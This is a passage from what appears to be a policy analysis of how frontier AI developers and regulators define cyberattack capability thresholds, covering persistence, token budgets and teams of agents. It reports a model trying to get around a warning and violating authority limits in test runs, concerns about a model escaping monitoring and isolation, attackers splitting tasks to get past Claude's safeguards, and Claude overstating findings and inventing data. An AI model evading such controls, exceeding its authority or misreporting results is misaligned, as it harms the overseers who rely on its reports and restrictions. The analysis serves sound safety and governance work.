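Thresholds also differ in whether they count many small harms together. Suppose a model helps 10,000 criminals each steal an extra $200,000. The total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near a catastrophe. OpenAI's High level addresses this case directly, because the risk it describes is that automation will increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Meta's Cyber 3 also addresses it directly, since it covers large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind's wording can be read either way, and a definition based on single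 incidents excludes the case. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question whether thresholds should treat uplift spread across many novices differently from uplift that lets one attacker carry out a very large attack.

OpenAI mentions one harm that the other companies don't include in their cyber thresholds. A model at the High level that could also work for long periods without direction might get past the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI uses to control it. The company would then find it harder to track every other risk from the model, including those unrelated to cyberattack. At the High level, OpenAI therefore calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour during large-scale internal use, as well as against outside misuse.

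### How Google DeepMind went from two levels to one

Google DeepMind's threshold used to be more specific. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), from February of that year, had two critical levels for cyber:

- "Cyber autonomy level 1" applied to a model that drastically reduced the cost of end-to-end attacks on organisations with "a limited security posture", for example by automating them fully.
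- "Cyber uplift level 1" applied to a model that significantly assisted high-impact attacks and cut their overall cost or resources by "an order of magnitude or more".

The autonomy level covered large numbers of cheap attacks on weak targets, while the uplift level covered attacks on critical businesses, governments and national infrastructure by groups that were already fairly well resourced.

The Frontier Model Forum's table, which draws on version 3.0 from September 2025, lists only the uplift level, in its current wording. Version 3.1 keeps it. The tenfold saving, the weakly defended target and the reference to full automation no longer appear.

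Google DeepMind's version history gives no reason for the change. It gives only a date for version 3.0, and the notes on version 3.1 don't discuss the change. The older text suggests two possible explanations. In version 2.0 the company conceded that people with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations, so automating such attacks may have seemed too minor for a framework about severe harm. It also wrote that it was "not clear to what extent" its levels would translate into real-world harm. A threshold defined by harm avoids that problem, because a model reaches it only if it would cause severe harm.

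The revised threshold is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to assess. Researchers can try to estimate whether costs would fall tenfold, and the cost survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, described in the previous section, was an attempt by Google DeepMind's own staff to make such estimates possible. To apply the new wording, the company also has to estimate how much harm the saving would lead to, which the survey didn't attempt. Outsiders also have less to check that assessment against.

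The change may also have narrowed what the framework covers. Under version 2.0, a model that made attacks on small, badly protected businesses almost free would have reached a critical level regardless of how much damage resulted. Now it would reach one only if the company adds up the damage across attacks and the total amounts to "severe scale".

The recommended protection became stricter. Version 2.0 recommended Security Level 2, from a scale by the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against theft. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Google DeepMind thinks state-backed attackers might also want such a model. It decided against a higher level because automated defences and other adaptations could limit the damage from a theft, and stronger security would slow innovation.

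### Anthropic's two documents

The Frontier Model Forum's January table also has an Anthropic entry from the company's 2025 policy. It describes the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Examples include new zero-day chains, complex malware and extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions. The Forum classes this as a capability threshold, although the policy only listed it for investigation.

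Even that entry has since disappeared. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the four rows of the threshold table in version 3.4, from July, cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research and development. The changelog doesn't mention cyber. Anthropic may have dropped the entry because it now reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Few cyberattacks would qualify, even among those that did billions of dollars of damage.

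In the same policy, Anthropic declines to adopt any law's definition of catastrophic risk and leaves those definitions to separate compliance documents. It announced one of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. The framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control, and it has a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks. The announcement doesn't give the wording of the tiers, so it can't be used to compare them with OpenAI's.

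Anthropic therefore does have graded cyber levels, but they are in the document it wrote for regulators. It says its voluntary policy sets out what it believes best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. For cyber, however, the legal document is currently the more demanding of the two, at least in what it covers. OpenAI has also divided its commitments between a voluntary framework and a legal one, but it kept cyber in both.

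### The legal definitions

The EU's code of practice lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that its signatories must always assess. METR describes this as the risk that a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance against critical infrastructure, by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers or by making offensive operations significantly more damaging. The definition is broader than most company thresholds because it covers both help for novices and greater power for attackers who are already skilled, but it gives no number for what counts as significant.

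The code lets companies choose the numbers for their thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares company frameworks with the code's requirements, signatories must establish "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk and explain how these guide their decisions. So a company can choose what to measure, but it can't meet the code just by copying the definition of cyber offence.

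California takes the opposite approach and fixes the amount of harm. The limits of 50 deaths and $1 billion in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* come from the state's Senate Bill 53, though the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The law also limits which incidents count, and includes a cyberattack if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. This resembles the autonomous scenario in company thresholds but differs greatly from Microsoft's and Amazon's scenarios, in which a person uses the model to attack.

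California's law specifies the level of harm it covers, but not which capabilities would create a risk of that harm. As METR's annotations show, it requires large developers to define and assess thresholds for identifying these capabilities, and allows them to use several tiers. Under the European code, developers have to set both the level of harm and the capability thresholds.

### Who decides what the words mean

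The main criticism of vague thresholds is that they leave the decision to the company that wants to release the model. The Future of Life Institute writes that company frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. A vague threshold would matter less if an independent auditor interpreted it, and a numerical one would limit a company's freedom even if it audited itself. Without either, a developer under commercial pressure can decide that a target wasn't hardened or that the uplift wasn't significant, and nobody outside the company can show that it was wrong.

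Developers reply that fixed tests quickly go out of date. Anthropic specified its evaluations in advance until a revision in October 2024. It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards well before a model reached the real level of concern. It also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Since then it has required a positive argument that a model is far enough from a threshold. In the same revision it dropped some fixed numbers from its testing method, including a rule about how much computing power to use for elicitation, because new research could make them obsolete.

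Anthropic's later experience with a different threshold, for automated research, provides some evidence for this reply. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was how to treat a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. The numbers in the threshold didn't settle that, so Anthropic had to decide what it was worried about.

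Many of the vague words in cyber thresholds need a definition rather than a test, so this argument against fixed tests doesn't apply to them. Anthropic supplies such definitions in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A footnote gives a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities as an example of a "well-resourced team". Other footnotes explain that a "small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds, that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and that the weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. These definitions make Anthropic's meaning much clearer to outsiders without relying on a benchmark that a stronger model could saturate.

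No cyber threshold in the table is as explicit. Amazon's moderately skilled actor and Meta's "fully patched" network come closest, with one example each. Some words may be harder to define for cyber because security practice changes constantly. A definition of "hardened" based on what was good in 2025 could soon describe a poorly protected target. That doesn't excuse leaving "severe" undefined, since an amount of damage in dollars needs little more than an adjustment for inflation. Google DeepMind could state the amount of harm it has in mind without committing to any particular test.

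OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls its tiers "measurable thresholds" and describes them as an attempt to quantify capabilities, but the published descriptions contain no numbers. The framework also mentions performance levels, set in advance, that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. If those levels are numerical, OpenAI has a more precise rule than the one it publishes, and outsiders can't check how the company applies it. The framework gives no reason for keeping such details private, though there may be good ones, such as preventing developers from training models to the test.

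Anthropic accepts part of the criticism, acknowledging that flexible standards create a problem because one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. For now, it plans to have outside reviewers comment publicly on some of its risk reports. It calls this an experiment because there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for such work.

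## How persistence across sessions enters the thresholds

### Two meanings of persistence

An agent's persistence is its ability to carry on with a task over long periods or separate runs. It is independent of an intruder's persistence, which is continued access to a machine. A short script can install a backdoor in seconds, while an agent can spend two days looking for flaws in a program on its own computer without access to anyone else's. Of the two, the agent's persistence affects how much of an attack a model can do alone.

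The main technical obstacle to persistence is the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take into account at once. Every command returns output, so a long attack produces more text than fits. One remedy is compaction, in which the agent condenses its history when the window fills up and continues from there. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, to work this way over millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single task. Resuming in a separate run is harder because the agent retains only what it saved in notes or files during the earlier run.

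### What the thresholds imply

None of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's table mentions persistence across sessions in its cyber thresholds, and none sets a minimum working time. Some of the wording implies persistence, however. A model that carries out an attack "end-to-end" has to keep working for as long as the attack takes. If it does so "without human intervention", or "given only a high level desired goal", it also has to keep track of its earlier work without a person's help.

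How much persistence this requires depends on the attack. A model that could take over a corporate network would reach Meta's first threshold whether it needed one three-hour run or two weeks, so a fast enough model could reach it without much persistence.

Amazon's threshold and most of Microsoft's describe a person using the model. That person can save the results, open a new session and explain where the work left off, so a model with no memory between sessions could still reach these thresholds. But a beginner may not know which results to pass on, so an agent that keeps track of its own work probably helps beginners more than experts.

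OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to naming persistence, since one of its Tier 2 examples is running long, stealthy campaigns. METR's template has tiers for tasks that take a human 8 and 40 hours, but a model may need far less time or far more.

### Consistency and long-range autonomy

OpenAI has also used a related criterion in its system cards, the testing and safeguards reports it publishes with its models. For the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI analysed past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and "consistency in operations", which lets an attacker do more damage or avoid discovery. The model did not reach the High level, which OpenAI said "requires sustained consistency". Even a pattern of occasional mistakes would be incompatible with large-scale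 attacks.

OpenAI measured consistency by how often the model succeeded in a single attempt at a task from CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications. This shows how reliably a model completes separate, fairly simple tasks, which is different from staying with one long task. But the two abilities are connected because a long attack is made up of smaller tasks. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at 90% of them will complete ten in a row about 35% of the time. At 87%, it will do so about 25% of the time.

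Those percentages are the CVE-Bench scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the older model lacked the consistency that the High level requires, while the newer one was the first to pass all three tests. OpenAI also describes the two scores as comparable. It ran 34 challenges three times each, so the three-percentage-point difference amounts to about three attempts, a very small margin if CVE-Bench decided which model passed.

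OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the Critical level, which has no separate criterion for consistency or working time. OpenAI accounts for sustained work in its threat model instead. It assesses misuse "at the operation and campaign level", and considers whether Astra reduces the effort needed to link the steps of an attack and sustain an intrusion. It also warns that a user could combine permissible steps from different sessions and accounts into a harmful whole. The user, rather than the model, would then maintain continuity between sessions, and safeguards that check one session at a time may miss the attack.

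OpenAI's framework includes a form of persistence but sets no threshold for it. In April 2025 OpenAI listed "Long-range Autonomy" as a research category, meaning an ability that could pose a risk of severe harm but does not yet meet the criteria for tracking. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not explain which criterion long-range autonomy failed, though measurability seems likely, since the company was still developing threat models and tests for its research categories. The High and Critical levels apply only to tracked categories, so greater sustained autonomy matters for a cyber threshold only if it makes the model better at cyberattack.

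### Why working time matters

There is some evidence that persistence across context windows improves a model's performance on cyber tasks. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. In the newer model's system card, OpenAI named the model's improved handling of long tasks as one of the main causes. Most cyber challenges involve exploring many paths, and the output quickly fills the context window, so OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows.

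Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber ability, evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction and found it no better than GPT-5. It solved nine of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, whereas GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. Irregular's challenges differed from OpenAI's, which could also explain the contrast between their results, but the contrast is what one would expect if much of the gain came from longer work.

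In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*) that models' ability to work for extended periods was the "forcing function" behind the warning. He added that brute-force attacks relying on this ability are easier to defend against, and that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily".

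Matin's argument is plausible for an agent that makes thousands of attempts against a live network, because failed logins and scans leave traces. It doesn't apply to work that defenders can't see. An agent looking for flaws in a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer can fail for days without anyone noticing, and needs to touch the real target only when it has a working exploit. The argument also gets weaker as models become more consistent, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives defenders less to detect.

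### Cyber time horizons

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks changes in the length of cyber tasks these models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses self-contained tasks such as analysing a compiled program or exploiting a web application. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates of completion time for the rest. It used each model's success rates on all the tasks to estimate the model's time horizon at 80% reliability, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model is expected to complete 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, was 16 minutes.

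Those are minutes of human work, and the tasks do not require the agent to stop and resume. A time horizon is therefore only indirect evidence of persistence. A model might have a long horizon because it keeps working for a long time, or because it does a day of human work in a few minutes.

To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each point in time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the slower rate, the horizon becomes about 2.8 times as long in a year, and at the faster rate almost six times. The February estimate rests on few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

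Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over the same period. For offensive cyber tasks, the firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks of about three hours with a 50% success rate, which gives a longer horizon than the 80% rate AISI uses.

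Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because the test had too few tasks that were difficult for them. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Without tasks that the models fail, evaluators can't find the task length at which the models become unreliable. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

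### What a fixed budget hides

AISI measured these horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit makes it possible to compare models released at different times, but it makes the measured horizons lower than what the models can achieve, especially the newer ones.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports tests that AISI and Irregular ran with much larger token budgets. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady gains required exponentially more computation. Even so, a run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and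 always less than $60. That adds up for an evaluator who has to repeat many tasks, but it is very little for a criminal with one valuable target.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that an agent can use extra tokens to work longer on one attempt or to make several shorter attempts. Only the longer attempt involves persistence. AISI's March post gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the 5% is the chance of success on every short attempt, and each attempt uses its whole budget, an attacker would need 40 million tokens per success with short attempts and about 167 million with long ones, so persistence would waste money. The 5% might instead mean that the model can do a few easy tasks in two million tokens and never the others, in which case repeating short attempts wouldn't help. Long attempts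 are also better when one failure would alert the defenders.

A fixed budget affects the longest tasks most. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. The relationship is loose, since Mythos Preview completed tasks of eight hours and more within the 2.5-million-token limit. But on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's chart of progress on this attack, reproduced in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, shows older models leveling off early and the newest climbing steeply after the first million tokens. AISI tested budgets of up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably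 keep improving beyond that.

The token budget also changes the estimated time horizon. At the frontier in mid-2026, AISI put the horizon at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's May results was 12 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three months.

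A threshold stated in hours is incomplete without a token budget. If a developer set one at eight hours and 80% reliability, the same frontier models would fall below it with 2.5 million tokens and above it with 50 million. METR's eight-hour tier, which uses 50% reliability, has no token budget. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on completing a 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget. But if they set that budget below 30 million tokens, none of the models AISI tested on The Last Ones would trigger the threshold.

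The token budget can change which of two models looks more dangerous. On ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires models to turn known flaws into working exploits, GPT-6 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol when both used similar numbers of tokens. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score, 30.3% against 22.1%, by using many more tokens.

The cost per success, a measure suggested by Irregular, could help evaluators choose a budget. It is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed often, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who cares about cost would choose the budget at which it is lowest. An attacker backed by a state might spend far more, so a developer worried about such groups would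 need to test larger budgets.

### Long runs and always-on agents

AISI and Irregular set their limits in tokens or turns, and their posts don't report how many hours the agents worked. OpenAI reported the hours for two tests of Astra, in which the model had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating-system kernel. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools. They could supervise it for safety and check its results, but not offer ideas or direct the research.

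Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked it to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. The kernel exploit took less than 12 hours. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, so it may have done much more work than a single agent could in those hours.

These results are good evidence that a model can do useful offensive work for more than a day without expert guidance. But OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts it made, and neither test included a security team that might have interrupted the work. The browser test also comes close to testing whether an agent can resume a task, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether Astra still had its earlier work in context or had to reconstruct it from saved files.

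In late September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and need this ability. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work and follows up by email or text message. In an appendix to Astra's system card, OpenAI describes tests of whether longer time budgets make the model less likely to follow its instructions. The budgets ranged from four minutes to a year, but the time was simulated. Astra received a deadline and a clock tool that let it wait.

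The time budget made little difference. Astra tried to get around a warning in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute budget and 15.0% with a one-year budget. OpenAI cautions that the one-year setting was unusual for the model and that Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks there, so the lower figure may only reflect less effort. Adding more tasks had a clearer effect. OpenAI gave the agent a series of tasks in one environment and often changed the limits on its authority between tasks. When the number of tasks between the first and last rose from five to ten, the share of runs with moderate violations of those limits rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. There were no severe violations.

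These tests measure behaviour, and the appendix contains no new test of what an always-on agent could achieve in a cyberattack. OpenAI relies on Astra's earlier results and treats dots as Critical. It also checked some of its cyber safeguards, which blocked 92% of exploit-development and red-teaming requests both in dots and in its ordinary coding product.

This shortcut is reasonable for Astra because the framework has no level above Critical, but it would be less reasonable for a model below that level. OpenAI used automated tests to place GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, below Critical, and doesn't report giving it a long expert-supervised test like Astra's. Dots don't run on Sol, but other developers can build software that keeps a model working. If such software helps as much as compaction seems to have helped in 2025, a model could fall below a threshold in a standard test and cross it as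 an always-on agent. Part of OpenAI's Critical level allows for this by referring to a "tool-augmented model", but evaluators would have to test the model with those tools.

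## How collaboration between agents enters the thresholds

The software around a model can also let it work with copies of itself. In OpenAI's browser and kernel tests, Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are extra agents that take on parts of a task. A threshold could refer to what one agent can do or to what many can do together, and whether a model meets it may depend on which is meant.

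A developer that tests a model only as a single agent may place it below a threshold that a team of copies would cross. If the developer also tests teams, it has to decide how large they can be, because even a weak model might look dangerous with a thousand copies and a budget that no attacker could afford.

### Models and systems

None of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's table mentions agents working together, and most of the thresholds refer to a model. Microsoft writes "the model" at all four of its levels. Amazon writes "AI at this level", which could mean a model or something larger. Meta doesn't say who or what carries out its first two outcomes, so the automated compromise of a well-protected network would count whether one agent did it or many.

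The Forum's own text is looser. It refers to an "AI model or system" that could help novices and to "AI systems" that could carry out attacks alone. The closest it comes to collaboration is a warning about scale, that autonomous systems could act against many targets at once, but the agents wouldn't have to cooperate on any of those attacks.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by developing zero-day exploits or by carrying out whole attacks. OpenAI's definition uses the term "tool-augmented model" for the first and only "model" for the second. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached this level, it described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access". The announcement doesn't mention subagents, so it is unclear whether OpenAI counts them as tools.

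The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced models, lists "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" as a possible source of risk. By that definition, a model directing 64 subagents is a tool-augmented model, and OpenAI was right to credit Astra with the subagents' work.

Google DeepMind's critical levels are points at which "models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, but the company defines each level by the capabilities "a model must possess". Its glossary defines "model" but not "system". Under its testing rule, the company tries to use suitable supporting software and enough computing power to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". The threshold therefore applies to the model, but the evidence can come from a system built around it. If attackers commonly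 run models in teams, the rule implies that Google DeepMind should test teams, although the company decides which systems are likely.

The EU chapter takes a similar approach. It applies to models, not AI systems, but says companies should consider the system architecture, software and computing resources they can reasonably foresee. Its list of possible risk sources includes parallelisation, interactions with other AI systems, and a tendency to collude or fail to coordinate with them. Its definition of cyber offence mentions "attack scaling". Companies have to draw on both when they identify risks, but they don't have to mention teams of agents in their thresholds.

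The chapter is stricter about testing. It requires evaluators to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers and the way the company expects people to use the model. Expected use includes planned products. It also includes known uses of similar models, unless the company can rule out similar use of its own model. A company that sells a product in which a model directs subagents would therefore have to test the model in an equivalent setup.

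METR based its template largely on this chapter, and likewise lists "compute parallelization" and "interactions with other AI systems" among the factors to consider. But the template's eight-hour cyber tier refers to "an elicited AI model" and to challenges that would take one expert a working day. METR justifies the tier by saying such a model would automate attacks that now require teams of skilled people. Challenges sized for one expert measure this ability indirectly, because a team also has to divide up the work and combine the results.

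OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) warned of attacks at "unprecedented speed and scale". Eleven days later, OpenAI said it would revise its framework to better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". That phrase could include teams of agents, but the announcement doesn't mention them.

### More attempts and harder tasks

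Running copies in parallel increases the number of attempts. Suppose each of thirty copies attacks a different organisation and has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one succeeds, even though the model is no more skilled. If each copy had no chance of success, running thirty wouldn't help. Extra copies also help less when they fail for the same reason, and they probably will, because they have the same gaps in their knowledge.

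A team of agents might complete a task that one agent can't do at all. A lone agent can run out of room in its context window, whereas each member of a team has to track only part of the material. A team may also finish sooner, but some steps can't begin until others are complete. If agents can share 80% of the work and one agent must do the rest, 64 agents are about 4.7 times as fast as one, and adding more can't make the team more than five times as fast.

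Most cyber thresholds describe a kind of attack without giving a success rate, so extra attempts matter mainly when the model already succeeds occasionally. Extra attempts matter more when a threshold specifies a success rate. A model that solves a challenge 20% of the time has a 59% chance of at least one success in four independent attempts. That is above the 50% in METR's template, but the template doesn't specify whether four copies working separately count as one model.

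### Comparisons of teams with single agents

Published comparisons differ on how much teamwork helps. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent on security challenges in standard capture-the-flag categories. With GPT-5, the team's success rate was 36 percentage points higher on reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), 40 points higher on exploiting compiled programs, and 28 points higher on cryptography. The team took 23 to 30 minutes on the reverse-engineering tasks, compared with 54 to 65 for the single agent.

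On one exploitation task, GPT-5 succeeded 20% of the time alone and 80% of the time in a team. xAI's Grok-4 went from 20% to 100%. The researchers attribute the team's advantage to fewer breakdowns in reasoning. On tasks like this one, a single agent often began with a plausible plan but couldn't improve it.

The results for a single task may come from very few runs, since rates of 20%, 80% and 100% are consistent with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5 succeeded once on its own and four times in a team, and a gap at least that large in the team's favour would occur by chance about one time in ten. The gains across whole categories are stronger evidence.

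A team may also do better because it uses more computation. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a review of research on automated security testing, cites Anthropic's figure that a multi-agent system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a similar single agent. With that many tokens, a single agent could make three full attempts and most of a fourth. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the agent would succeed at least once 49% of the time with three attempts and 59% with four. If a team raised the success rate from 20% to 80%, extra attempts could then account for roughly half to two-thirds of the increase.

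The token figure comes from a different system, so it is only an illustration. But it shows why a fair comparison has to give both sides the same total budget and let the single agent use its budget for repeated attempts. Comparing solving times isn't enough, because several agents working at once can use more computation in less time.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compares many frameworks for automated penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). On easy challenges, most single-agent frameworks did about as well as the best multi-agent ones. Three single-agent frameworks were among the top six by score. This surprised the researchers, since much academic work has gone into designing teams of agents.

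These results may be consistent with those of *When LLMs Team Up*. A team has little room to improve on a task that one agent can already do. Complete frameworks also differ in more than the number of agents, so a well-made single agent may beat a badly organised team. But researchers who build a team of agents may put more effort into it than into the single agent they compare it with, which would exaggerate the benefit of teamwork.

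Even counting the agents can be difficult. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* classed a framework built on a commercial coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, as a single agent unless the framework explicitly defined others, because the coding agent's internals couldn't be inspected. But a coding agent may start subagents, so some of the successful "single agents" may have been teams. For the same reason, a threshold that referred to the number of agents would be hard for outsiders to check.

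### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented use of a team of agents in real attacks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it says was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. The initial targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

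The attackers ran copies of Claude on several targets at once and split each operation into smaller tasks for different agents. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as breaking into a system or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

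If people had to do only 10–20% of the work in each operation, the same staff could run five to ten times as many. That would exceed the doubling of productivity in OpenAI's 2023 draft, and at the upper end it would match the tenfold saving that Google DeepMind once used as a threshold. But this estimate is probably too high, because some of the AI's work was useless. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors could do more damage in a team, where one agent may base its work on another's false report.

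Anthropic's account is hard for outsiders to check. It doesn't name the victims or explain how Anthropic linked the group to China. It also contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that would help other investigators recognise the same attackers. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude but not what else the group did.

The 80–90% estimate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. At its peak, the attack made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. That is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of skill, since an ordinary scanning program also works much faster than a person. Anthropic describes the attack as "largely executed without human intervention", although people approved the main escalations. That description is fair for the number of actions but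 less so for the decisions that mattered most.

In the campaign, attackers used teams of agents against real organisations with some success, but there is no comparison with a single agent given the same time and budget, so we can't tell whether they needed a team. Dividing the work also helped the attackers get past the model's safeguards, because each part of the attack looked legitimate in isolation. A capability test with the safeguards removed would not measure that benefit.

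### Whether "end-to-end" already covers teams

The case for leaving the thresholds as they are is that they describe results. An automated takeover of a well-protected network is just as serious whether one agent or a team carries it out, and Meta's wording already covers attacks by teams. A separate criterion for teamwork could also become outdated quickly, because a stronger model may do alone what its predecessor needed a team to do. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* gives some reason to doubt that teams are generally better even now.

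This argument works only if developers test teams of agents. If a company tests one agent and it fails to complete an end-to-end attack, a team running the same model might still succeed. Google DeepMind's testing rule and the EU chapter reduce the risk of missing this without changing any threshold. For attacks on a single target, a clear commitment to test realistic teams would probably reduce that risk more than adding "multi-agent" to a threshold.

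The phrase "end-to-end" describes how much of one attack a model can do, but not how many attacks a group can run at once. The 2025 campaign illustrates this gap. People approved its main steps, so it doesn't fit OpenAI's Critical level and doesn't clearly fit Meta's "automated" compromise. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, so Microsoft's reference to "novel" strategies may not apply. If Anthropic is right that they were state-sponsored, they weren't the novices in the Forum's other main scenario.

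OpenAI's High level fits the campaign better, because it covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Skilled labour is one such bottleneck. A team of agents can reduce the need for it while people stay in charge, so the High level can cover such teams without mentioning them. But a handful of intrusions among about 30 targets doesn't show how far the model behind the campaign removed that bottleneck, or whether it reached the High level.

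Whether a threshold is defined for a model or for a whole system can also affect how strongly a company protects the model's weights. For one of its levels on automated AI research, Google DeepMind expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" rather than from a model alone. It treats this as a reason against very costly security, since a thief who took only the weights would lack the rest of the system. The company doesn't apply this reasoning to cyber, and the 2025 campaign suggests that doing so would be risky. Those attackers built their own software to coordinate the agents, but it mainly connected existing tools, so a capable group that stole a model's weights might be able to build the rest.

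Teams that combine several companies' models raise a problem that neither wording solves. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* suggests that mixing models could make a team more stable, because each model would have less influence on the result. Suppose two companies' models can complete an attack together, but neither can do so alone, even when many copies of it work together. Each company could test its own model thoroughly, correctly find it below the threshold and release it. Companies following the EU chapter would consider interactions with other AI systems, so each might foresee the danger, but no threshold in the Forum's table makes either company responsible for what the two models can do together.

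## How evaluations test attacks that span several systems

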